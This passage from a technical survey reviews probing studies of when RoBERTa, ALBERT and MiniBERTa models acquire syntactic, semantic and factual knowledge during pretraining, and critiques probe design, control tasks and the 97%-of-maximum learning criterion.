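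The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher $S$. This test requires no training, so it serves as a check on LKT. If both curves rise early, the probe is less likely to be the cause of the rise in LKT.

Liu and colleagues also trained the LKT classifier on two kinds of input that involve no language model. One is a random vector for each word type, which shows how accurate the classifier can be by memorising words. The other is GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 that ignore context.

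### When each kind of knowledge levels off

The LKT probes reach the 97% mark at about step 200,000, after roughly 25 billion tokens. This is just over halfway through the first pass over the corpus, so the scores level off while the model is still training on new text. Liu and colleagues report little variation among the LKT tasks.

Results on BLiMP are more uneven. Irregular verb forms, determiner-noun agreement and subject-verb agreement reach the mark at least as fast as the LKT probes. The other two phenomena that Liu and colleagues single out, filler-gap dependencies and island effects, take longer. Both concern questions and similar constructions. Filler-gap dependencies link a word such as "what" to the position where its phrase would normally stand, and island effects are restrictions on where such a gap may occur.

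Scores for filling gaps in statements from SQuAD (a question-answering dataset) and ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge), which test facts and common sense, climb slowly throughout training. Scores on some other tests of this kind, including one on resolving ambiguous pronouns, fluctuate or fall. RoBERTa learns little on most of the reasoning tests. It compares the sizes of objects no better than chance, and it scores best on a test of words like "always" and "never" before any training. Its score on a test of antonyms rises quickly, drops during the first half of training and recovers towards the end.

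### What the 97% mark measures

The test of "always" and "never" shows a weakness in how Liu and colleagues measure when a model learns a test. They count the updates the model needs to reach 97% of its highest score at any checkpoint. By this measure, the model counts as having learned the test at step 0, although training only lowered its score.

They also describe the LKT result inconsistently. They write that 97% of the *improvement* occurs within the first 20% of training, which is a stricter criterion than reaching 97% of the *maximum*. The two are equivalent only if the untrained model scores zero. For example, if a probe scores 85% on an untrained model and 97% on the best checkpoint, then 97% of the maximum is a score of 94.1%, which represents about 76% of the improvement (9.1 of 12 points). Reaching 97% of the improvement would take a score of 96.6%.

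In general, if the untrained model scores $s_0$ and the best checkpoint scores $M$, the share of the improvement complete at the mark is

$$\frac{0.97M - s_0}{M - s_0}$$

and this share shrinks as the starting score approaches the best one.

| Untrained model | Best checkpoint | 97% of the best score | Share of the improvement complete by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 19.4% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 87.3% | 93% |
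| 85% | 97% | 94.1% | 76% |
| 95% | 97% | 94.1% | the untrained model is already past the mark |

The 20% figure for LKT is probably relative to the maximum. Liu and colleagues compare it directly with marks for other tasks that they describe as 97% of the best performance, and their definition is consistent with this.

This matters for the comparison between syntax and facts. Imagine that every score approaches its maximum along a simple exponential curve,

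$$s(t) = M - (M - s_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means faster learning. The curve reaches 97% of its maximum at

$$t = \tau \ln \frac{M - s_0}{0.03\,M}$$

The probe that goes from 85% to 97% takes $1.4\,\tau$ to reach its mark, and a factual test that goes from 0% to 20% takes $3.5\,\tau$. If the two were learned at the same speed and the probe reached its mark at 20% of training, the factual test would reach its own at about 50%. Tests that ask for one word out of the whole vocabulary do start near zero, while linear probes for parts of speech usually start much higher. So the measure alone could produce a good part of the gap that Liu and colleagues report between linguistic and factual knowledge.

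The measure favours tasks on which guessing already scores well, but this probably does not explain the whole order in which tasks are learned. The commonsense tests in CAT ask the model to choose between a few sentences, so the measure should favour them too, yet most of them still take more than half of training. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of data volume appears below, rescaled their scores to remove the starting level and found the same order.

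The starting score also depends on the probe. In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, non-linear classifiers did very well even on an untrained RoBERTa. Because the marks are based on unsmoothed scores, a single checkpoint that scores unusually high by chance can shift both the maximum and the point in training at which a mark is reached.

### Changing the corpus

Liu and colleagues repeated the pretraining separately on 12 gigabytes each of Wikipedia, news and stories. The order of learning was the same for all three. Final scores differed most for facts, which the model learned very slowly from stories. This fits with several of the factual tests coming from Wikipedia. Stories also gave the worst results on most commonsense tests, even though researchers often use them to study common sense.

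LKT scores depended less on the source than BLiMP scores did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the LKT classifier's extra training on annotated text. If they are right, a trained probe partly hides differences between models, so a flat stretch in its accuracy curve is weaker evidence that the model isn't changing.

They also compared training on 4, 12 and 36 gigabytes of text. Going from 4 to 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia hardly changed the final scores. Moving from there to a 36-gigabyte mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories made learning faster and raised scores on every kind of knowledge. Both steps triple the amount of text, but only the second adds new kinds, so it is reasonable to infer that variety matters more than quantity at this scale. Even the smallest corpus is large, at about 900 million tokens if it has the same ratio of tokens to gigabytes as the full corpus.

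### The order in which ALBERT learns words

Chiang and colleagues chose ALBERT because they wanted to keep about 1,000 checkpoints. ALBERT's checkpoints are smaller than BERT's because its twelve layers share one set of parameters, while each BERT layer has its own. The researchers trained ALBERT on 16 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books.

Before fitting any probes, Chiang and colleagues gave the model two tasks. In token reconstruction, the model must recover each token of an unmasked sentence from its final representation. In mask prediction, it must guess a hidden word. They grouped the words by part of speech and divided each group's accuracy by its accuracy at the end of pretraining.

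ALBERT learned to reconstruct function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns. It learned mask prediction in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately. Among verb forms, the third-person singular present ("walks") was the easiest to reconstruct and the present participle ("walking") the hardest. A BERT model trained on the same text also learned content words after function words, and it learned faster than ALBERT.

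These curves don't show when the model learned the categories themselves, because the part-of-speech tags are used only to group words for scoring. A hidden determiner has a handful of likely candidates, while a hidden proper noun has thousands, so the model could learn to predict determiners first even if it did not encode the category at all. The model also learned tokens ranked 50th to 99th in frequency sooner than rarer ones, but there was no clear difference between tokens around rank 300 and those around rank 1,550. Chiang and colleagues infer that frequency and part of speech both affect how early a token is learned.

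### ALBERT's probe scores

Chiang and colleagues then fitted linear probes for two syntactic tasks, parts of speech and constituents, and two semantic tasks, semantic role labelling (who did what to whom) and coreference resolution (which expressions refer to the same thing).

On layer 8, scores for both syntactic tasks rose very fast during the first 100,000 steps (10% of training), then fluctuated without improving further. Semantic role labelling peaked at around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. Because all four curves have a similar shape, Chiang and colleagues conclude that ALBERT develops syntactic and semantic knowledge simultaneously. They judged the plateau by eye, so the 10% for ALBERT and the 20% for RoBERTa's linguistic probes do not measure the same quantity.

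The curves also differ by layer. Layers near the output start out less accurate than layers near the input, then overtake them, and decline after peaking. Because all of ALBERT's layers share the same parameters, these differences reflect only how many times the model has applied the same computation. Accuracy can fall at one layer while the information remains easy to read from others, and a probe on a mix of layers, like the one for RoBERTa, would tend to hide such a fall.

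Chiang and colleagues found a similar rise and plateau in BERT and in ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot words that another network has swapped into a sentence. The later decline near the output was especially visible in ELECTRA. They suggest that this is because its training task does not require it to predict words.

### A disagreement about knowledge

Chiang and colleagues state in their paper's summary that linguistic knowledge, world knowledge and performance on practical tasks "do not generally improve as pretraining proceeds". The body of the paper supports a weaker claim, because it reports that ALBERT generally gains world knowledge during pretraining, though the gains are unstable.

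Chiang and colleagues measured world knowledge with sentences such as "[X] is produced by [Y]", drawn from T-REx, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia. Accuracy improved on some relations, never improved on others, and rose and then fell on others still. At every checkpoint they show from 100,000 steps on, ALBERT correctly completed a sentence about which company produced the Nokia Lumia 800. It correctly completed one about the city Hamburg airport is named after at 200,000 steps, but not at 100,000, 500,000 or a million. They infer that the model's factual knowledge depends on the text it has seen recently, and that it tends to forget what it saw long before.

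Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tests. Chiang and colleagues used only a subset of T-REx, and T-REx scores level off quickly in RoBERTa too. Their ALBERT study did not include the SQuAD and ConceptNet tests, on which RoBERTa keeps improving. The difference between tests within RoBERTa is good evidence that the choice of tests matters, because the model is the same.

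This may not be the whole explanation. The reproduced RoBERTa has 125 million parameters, ten times as many as ALBERT, and was trained on a corpus more than ten times as large, so it could store more facts and had more of them in its training data. Chiang and colleagues repeated their word-prediction, probing and fine-tuning experiments on BERT and ELECTRA, which are about as large as RoBERTa, but not the experiment on world knowledge. That comparison would have helped separate the effect of the test from the effect of the model.

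None of this concerns syntax, on which the two studies agree. Both find an early rise and then a long stretch with little change.

### Which abilities keep improving

Most users of such models fine-tune them (continue training the whole model on labelled examples of a task) rather than reading facts or syntax out of them directly. If the syntax scores level off early, one might expect fine-tuned performance to keep improving for other reasons. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning 14 of their checkpoints on eight tasks.

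| Task | What the fine-tuned model must do | When RoBERTa reaches 97% of its best score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | 16% of training |
| SST-2 | tell positive from negative film reviews | 32% |
| MNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | after the linguistic probes, before the factual and commonsense ones |
| MRPC | decide whether two sentences are paraphrases | same range as MNLI |
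| SQuAD | find the answer to a question in a passage | same range as MNLI |
| WNLI | decide whether a sentence follows, given an ambiguous pronoun | same range, but later than MNLI |
| ReCoRD | fill a gap in a statement about a news article, using common sense | late |
| WSC | work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | later than every set of probes |

The idea that syntax plateaus while ability keeps improving clearly holds for ReCoRD and WSC. It fails for CoLA, which reaches its mark before the linguistic probes do, unsurprisingly, since CoLA is largely a test of grammar. Liu and colleagues describe both CoLA and SST-2 as faster than the linguistic probes, but SST-2, at 32%, comes after LKT at 20% and only slightly before BLiMP at 36%. The idea holds only partly for the four tasks in the middle range, which keep improving after the syntax scores level off but stop well before the end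 of training. MNLI even gets worse towards the end.

MNLI and WNLI share a format, as do SQuAD and ReCoRD. WNLI and ReCoRD depend more on common sense than their counterparts and also need more pretraining, which matches the slow rise in scores on the commonsense tests. Format cannot explain the delay because it is the same within each pair.

Chiang and colleagues took ALBERT checkpoints from every 50,000 pretraining steps and fine-tuned them on GLUE tasks, including CoLA, SST-2, MNLI and MRPC. The average score was 80.23 after 250,000 steps and 81.50 after a million. ALBERT had therefore reached 97% of its final score (79.06), the threshold Liu and colleagues use, by 250,000 steps. Most individual tasks were also close to their final scores by then, but scores kept improving on MNLI and on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

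MNLI performance improves with long pretraining in ALBERT but declines at the end of pretraining in RoBERTa. Each result comes from a single pretraining run, and Liu and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for every checkpoint because tuning each one would have taken too much compute. Different runs or settings could plausibly produce a difference this large, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from the contrast.

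### Varying the amount of text

A late checkpoint has had more updates than an early one and has usually been trained on more distinct text. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, isolated the effect of the amount of text by comparing finished models. They used the MiniBERTas, twelve RoBERTa models that Warstadt and others had pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three for each amount. They also used the official RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies.

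They ran ten probing tasks, three of them syntactic: parts of speech, dependencies and constituents. The probes are small non-linear networks. To each set of results they fitted a curve that gives the expected score after $n$ words,

$$E(n) = P_\infty - (P_\infty - P_0)\,e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}$$

where $P_0$ is the score with no pretraining, $P_\infty$ is the score that the curve approaches with unlimited text, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its position and steepness. This allowed them to report shares of the attainable improvement, which avoids the problem with the 97% mark. A high starting score no longer makes a task look faster.

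On this measure, the syntactic probes made 90% of their possible gains with about 10 million words, and all ten tasks together did so with fewer than 20 million. Zhang and colleagues compare amounts of this order to what a human learner hears. The semantic curve was still rising slightly after 100 million words, and a commonsense task on ambiguous pronouns improved markedly only between 1 billion and 30 billion. The models were trained on amounts of text a factor of ten or more apart, so the 10 million figure is interpolated and best read as an order of magnitude. The estimates do not depend much on the shape of the curve, because Zhang and colleagues got the same two figures in their 2020 preprint, where they fitted a logistic function instead.

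The gap between 10 million words and the 25 billion tokens that the reproduced RoBERTa processed before its linguistic probes reached the 97% mark comes partly from the stricter threshold and the different probes, but probably more from what the two numbers count. A model that learns from 10 million words rereads them until its predictions on held-out text stop improving, so that figure measures how much distinct text is enough. The RoBERTa figure measures how long one run took with a particular batch size and learning rate, when nearly every batch was new. This suggests that the number and size of the updates limit how early a syntax curve can rise more than a shortage of examples does.

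Syntax scores level off, but fine-tuned performance keeps improving with more pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. On most of them, performance improved fastest beyond 1 billion words, and it showed no sign of saturating at 30 billion, except possibly on one task. Raffel and colleagues had earlier found that about 500 million tokens were enough to match 34 billion on similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that Raffel's group used larger models with a different architecture and trained every model for the same number of updates, whereas the MiniBERTas stopped early.

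Zhang and colleagues could not identify what drives the later gains. Learning facts may be one cause, since scores on the LAMA tests grew fastest after 100 million words. They also cite Warstadt's group, who found that RoBERTa models learn to extract many linguistic features from little text but need billions of words before they prefer those features to superficial ones when generalising. If that is right, a syntax probe's accuracy can plateau while the model's reliance on syntax is still changing.

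### Syntax that takes more text

The 10-million-word figure applies to particular probes. On BLiMP, the same models need very different amounts of text to learn different constructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models of each size, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Words of pretraining text | All of BLiMP | Determiner-noun agreement | Subject-verb agreement | Filler-gap dependencies | Island effects |
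|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 49.3 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 94.4 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 62.0 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| 30 billion (official RoBERTa) | 85.4 | 97.0 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 80.7 |
| Humans | 88.6 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 84.9 |

The models learn agreement first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement usually links nearby words and occurs in most sentences, while the dependencies in questions span longer distances and are rarer. They place 90% of the possible improvement on filler-gap dependencies and island effects between 1 million and 100 million words, but their own scores suggest that it comes later. By 100 million words, the models had made only about half of the total gain on filler-gap dependencies and about 40% of the gain on island effects. With 10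 million words, they were still at chance on islands. The last step in the table changes the kind of text as well as the amount, because the official RoBERTa also trained on news and web pages, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that variety helps.

Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) ran Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on the twelve MiniBERTas in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* They also fine-tuned the models to tag parts of speech, parse dependencies and recognise paraphrases. The table again gives averages for each size, in per cent.

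| Words of pretraining text | True arcs recovered by the structural probe | Sentence root identified by the structural probe | Tagging accuracy after fine-tuning | Words with correct head and relation after fine-tuning | Paraphrase F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| 10 million | 61.2 | 69.4 | 94.4 | 79.9 | 84.8 |
| 100 million | 69.3 | 80.8 | 95.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
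| 1 billion | 73.6 | 84.2 | 96.0 | 85.7 | 89.6 |

The share of recovered arcs rises by 17 points between 1 million and 1 billion words. Less than a third of that rise comes by 10 million words, whereas the fine-tuned parser makes about 70% of its gain by that point. Learning tree structure as a whole therefore seems to take more text than the 10-million-word figure implies. The 1-million-word baseline is uncertain, though, because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues report probing layer 7 of all models, but the models trained on 1 million words have only six layers and are smaller in other ways too.

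More text also did not reliably produce better judgements of sentences. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues used SyntaxGym, a set of tests that compare the probability a model assigns to a word in two versions of a sentence. For example, a full stop after "the students did not like the material" should be less probable if the sentence began with "Because". Models trained on a billion words did best on three of the six groups of tests, but models trained on 10 million and 100 million words clearly beat them on the group that includes this example. Two models trained on 100 million words each differed by 15 points on average. The structural probe recovered 71% of the arcs in one billion-word model and 77% in another, although the two were almost equally good at predicting words. This gap is larger than the average difference between models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words, so a curve through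 one model at each size could easily show the wrong shape.

The two studies probed the same twelve models but differed on when syntactic information is learned, mainly because their probes had different tasks. Zhang and colleagues used a non-linear classifier to label a word, phrase or pair of words that the task has already picked out. The structural probe is linear and has to place every word of the sentence in a single tree. Accuracy can plateau on the easier labeling task while there is still much room for improvement on the harder one.

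## How the design of the probe shapes the curve

Two probes can produce different curves for the same task and checkpoints. Liu and colleagues piloted non-linear probes on an untrained RoBERTa. These probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer, which lets them draw curved boundaries between labels. They scored much higher than linear probes, in some cases close to the maximum. A curve that starts near the maximum has little room to rise as the model learns, so Liu and colleagues used only linear probes.

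Even an untrained transformer gives "dog" and "bark" different vectors, so a strong classifier can learn which vectors belong to nouns if it has enough annotated examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training text, plus some correct guesses on the rest. For dependencies, the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first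 word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Two of their measurements show how similar accuracy can hide a difference in selectivity. They compared ELMo's trained layers with an untrained LSTM layer that reads the same word vectors, which can stand in for a late and an early checkpoint. A linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.3% on the untrained layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On the control task, it scored 75.7% on the untrained layer and 65.2% on the trained one. Selectivity was therefore 20.6 points on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one.

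The table gives accuracy in per cent, with selectivity in brackets. A bilinear probe extends a linear probe to pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Untrained layer | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.2 (26.0) | 96.6 (31.4) |
| Parts of speech, non-linear | 97.1 (1.6) | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.0 (8.8) |
| Dependency arcs, bilinear | 79.9 (−4.3) | 89.7 (6.7) | 84.5 (6.2) |
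| Dependency arcs, non-linear | 86.5 (−9.0) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 89.5 (1.4) |

If the untrained layer and layer 1 were the start and end of a training curve, training would seem to add 9.8 points on dependency arcs with the bilinear probe and 6.0 with the non-linear one. On parts of speech, it would seem to add 0.9 or 0.2 points, depending on the probe. The untrained layer has an advantage over a true step-0 checkpoint because its input word vectors come from the trained ELMo.

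Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on layer 2 cannot rely on word identity as much as one on the untrained layer, so it must use something the representation gained in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes the property. The figures support the narrower claim that words became harder to identify, because nearly all of the rise in selectivity comes from the fall in control accuracy. A layer that only lost information about the identity of some words, while their tags stayed readable, would produce the same rise.

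The probe's size matters even more than the layer. On ELMo's first layer, a non-linear probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% accuracy on real tags and 92.8% on random ones. Cutting it to 10 hidden units left accuracy on real tags at 97.2% but lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off some of its inputs and units during training, but it did not help here. Training the probe on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech but lowered accuracy on dependencies. Zhang and Bowman had earlier reduced the probe's training data to separate trained from untrained models, which differed little when the probe had plenty of examples.

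A smaller probe is not always better, though. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate dependency probes were non-linear, so the bilinear probe could not extract some of the information about trees.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also criticizes control tasks. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own capacity. Because each control label depends on the word's identity, a representation that identifies the word clearly makes the control task easier for any probe.

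### Information and its format

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining the probe. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one looks at anything, measured in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one has the representation. Nobody can compute the second term directly. A probe $q$ gives an estimate that is always too high:

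$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

The KL term is never negative, and it measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. A more accurate probe shrinks this term and brings the estimate closer to the truth. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use the best probe they can build, however large. On their definition, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure.

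They then prove a result that undermines their own definition as a way to study models. BERT's output cannot contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. It also contains no less if BERT gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. This assumption is mild because two vectors of several hundred real numbers are very unlikely to be identical. Therefore $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$, where $S$ is the sentence.

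The proof does not depend on whether anyone has trained the model. A masked model with random parameters also gives different vectors to different words in different sentences, so the argument extends to every checkpoint $t$ of a training run:

$$H_{q_t}(T \mid R_t) = H(T \mid S) + \mathrm{KL}_t$$

The first term on the right is the same at step 0 and at step 1,000,000, so the curve moves only when the second term changes. The second term is the shortfall of a particular probe trained on a particular set of examples. In an autoregressive model, a word's vector reflects only the text up to that word, but this limit is also the same at every checkpoint.

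A rising curve therefore shows the model rearranging information already in the sentence into a form the probe can extract. By the same argument, the late decline that Chiang and colleagues saw in ALBERT's upper layers would mean that the tags became harder for the linear probe to extract, since those layers still represented different sentences differently. With an ideal probe and unlimited examples, both curves would be flat.

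Liu and colleagues defend their ease-of-extraction view by arguing that a later classifier can use only the information that is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and urge researchers to study this, but they object that nobody had defined ease rigorously. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is large enough. Later studies of checkpoints measure ease by description length.

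The two sides disagree more about terms than about facts. On either view, a claim that a model learned dependencies by step 200,000 is incomplete unless it specifies the probe and how many examples the probe was trained on. There is a reasonable case for preferring linear probes, because a transformer's components begin by multiplying the representation by a matrix and so may favour information that a linear map can extract. But the components also apply non-linear steps afterwards, so a linear probe can still miss information that the model uses.

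### Guessing the tag from the word

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much a probe gains from context. In eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT with two inputs that ignore context. One identifies only the word itself, and the other is fastText, a set of fixed word vectors trained on large amounts of text. For English, the uncertainty in bits was as follows.

| Label | Before looking | Given the word only | Given its fastText vector | Given BERT's representation |
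|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Dependency relation | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

FastText alone removes 89% of the uncertainty about parts of speech, and BERT adds 4.4 percentage points. For dependency relations, where the probe reads both the word and its head, BERT adds 12.2 points. In six of the eleven languages, BERT does no better than fastText on parts of speech, and usually slightly worse. Under Pimentel and colleagues' theory, BERT cannot truly do worse, so they attribute these results to the difficulty of fitting probes to limited data.

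A part-of-speech curve can climb most of the way to its ceiling while the model learns only to group words by their usual category, before it can tell "cook" the noun from "cook" the verb. Context matters for the last few points, where the curve looks flattest. A criterion such as 97% of the maximum excludes any gains above that threshold.

### Nonsense words

A probe can also use meaning, rather than syntax, to guess the tree. In "The old chef bought fresh bread", someone who knows that chefs buy things and bread is bought can guess the arcs without any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove these cues. They took test sentences from a treebank of English web text and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that have the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", while keeping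 the trees the same. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both versions.

They scored one of their probes, the structural probe, by how well its predicted distances between words correlate with the true ones. The other, the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of distance function but is trained directly to recover the correct tree. They scored it by the share of arcs it recovers. With large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline made of fastText vectors and word positions.

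The structural probe's performance dropped more in relative terms. A baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common tree shape for each sentence length scores the same on both versions. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on normal sentences, so they may have learned to rely on meaning even where the representations also contained a purely grammatical signal. A fair test would train the probes on nonsense too, but the study had too few invented words for that. These words were also new to the language models, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

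A probe's syntax score may rise during pretraining because the model learns more about word meaning. Testing each checkpoint's probe on both normal sentences and nonsense versions of them would help to separate gains in syntax from gains in meaning. If the score kept rising on normal sentences but levelled off on nonsense ones, the later gains would probably come from meaning.

### Where structural probes fail

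*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examines which arcs a probe gets wrong, using the structural probe and its extension, the polar probe, trained on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. On ordinary text, accuracy fell as the two words connected by an arc were further apart and as the arc was deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probes did about as well as a method that measures distances in the raw representations.

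Tests on controlled sentences gave similar results. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on the subject-verb arc by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the two words were three positions apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often attached the verb to "cat" and got more parses wrong than right. It did worse when the nearby noun matched the subject in number, and worse still when the verb form was ungrammatical. In nested clauses, the probe did better on the innermost subject and verb, which are deepest in the tree but adjacent in the text, so distance in the text seems to matter more than depth.

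How predictable a word was to the model made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep ones, which seems to conflict with the drop in performance on invented words. The two findings can both hold, because invented words lack the familiar meaning and usual part of speech that an unexpected real word still has.

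The failures have several proposed explanations. Arcs between adjacent words dominate the probe's training data, the models may encode syntax in a curved form that a linear probe distorts, and the models themselves may get some structures wrong. Overall, the probes still recovered arcs far better than the raw representations or a baseline based on distance in the text.

Most arcs in a treebank are short and easy, so the curve for average accuracy may flatten once accuracy on these arcs stops improving, even if accuracy on long arcs is still rising. Separate curves for each distance between words would show whether this happens.

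### Two assessments from 2026

Of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues coded for outcome in their review, 85% recovered syntactic information from the model. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias may have inflated this share.

Graichen and colleagues also conclude that successful probing is not by itself a reliable measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are, or of whether the model uses them. Tests of models' own predictions show clear differences between constructions, with agreement easier than phenomena that involve meaning, but success rates in the probing studies show no substantial differences of this kind. They also call for more work on how syntax emerges during training. Researchers seem to have reached a similar conclusion about probing, because the number of probing studies on masked models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an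 influential critique of the method.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the probe around. Their encoding probe starts from linguistic features and tries to reconstruct the representation. For BERT, the syntactic features are the part of speech, the dependency label, the depth of the word and of the tree, the word's position and the sentence's length. FastText vectors represent the words themselves. A regression predicts BERT's vectors from all the features together, and Shen and colleagues record the share of variance it leaves unexplained, $UV$. They then refit it without one set of features $A$. The contribution of that set is

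$$\Delta_A = UV(\text{all features except } A) - UV(\text{all features})$$

Removing the syntactic features while keeping the fastText vectors raised the unexplained variance in BERT and in the speech models tested. Syntax therefore contributes something beyond its association with particular words. It contributes less than the words do, since removing the word vectors raised the unexplained variance more.

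The size of that contribution is less certain. Shen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on how rich and large each feature set is. Position and sentence length are only loosely syntactic, so part of the effect credited to syntax may be the model encoding where a word is in the sentence.

Their speech experiments show that a property can be easy to decode and still account for very little of a representation. In a model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in the top layers with fair accuracy, but removing the features for those sounds hardly affected the reconstruction. Similarly, during pretraining, probe accuracy for syntax might stay on its plateau while the share of the representation that syntax accounts for grows or shrinks. An encoding probe at each checkpoint could detect that change, but it would not show whether the model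 uses syntax, since it also only observes the representation.

### Controls at every checkpoint

The curve starts at the probe's score on an untrained copy of the model. Researchers should probe this copy with the same classifier, layers and annotated examples as the later checkpoints, because a weaker probe would lower the baseline and exaggerate the rise. They can then report the share of the attainable improvement reached at each step, as Zhang and colleagues did.

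A word-identity baseline shows how well the probe could do without context. The simplest version, used by Liu and colleagues, gives each word a fixed random vector. Its score is the same at every checkpoint, so it plots as a horizontal line. Probing the model's embedding layer at each checkpoint gives a baseline that changes during training, and the gap between this baseline and a higher layer's curve estimates how much context adds at each checkpoint. Conditional probing, which Shen and colleagues cite as an earlier remedy, instead gives the probe the word's identity along with the representation, so that the result does not count information the two share.

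The control task needs a fresh probe at every checkpoint, since words may become easier or harder to identify during training. Plotting control accuracy as its own curve is safer than plotting selectivity alone, because it shows whether a change in selectivity came from the real task or the control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a different control on small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Each control probe learns from labels shuffled between sequences, with the same capacity and training budget as the real probe, over ten shuffles and three model seeds. On the odd-or-even task, mean control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and the real probes scored above 99.9%. Shuffling labels between sequences breaks the link between word and label, so it would not detect a part-of-speech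 probe that memorises each word's usual tag, whereas a control that assigns each word a random tag would.

Control tasks take a lot of computation. For one task on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a single control task raises the number of probing rounds from 3,696 to 7,392, and ten shuffles raise it to 40,656. The obvious way to reduce this number is to probe fewer layers or checkpoints.

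The probe's budget covers its architecture, the number of annotated examples, the training steps and the tuning effort. All of these should stay the same across checkpoints, or a change in the budget may be mistaken for a change in the model. A fixed budget can still favour some checkpoints. For example, if the vectors grow in magnitude during pretraining, the same learning rate may suit late checkpoints better than early ones. Rescaling the vectors before fitting the probe would reduce that risk. Repeating the curve with a second, larger budget shows how much the timing of the plateau depends on the budget.

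## Description-length probing across MultiBERTs and Pythia checkpoints

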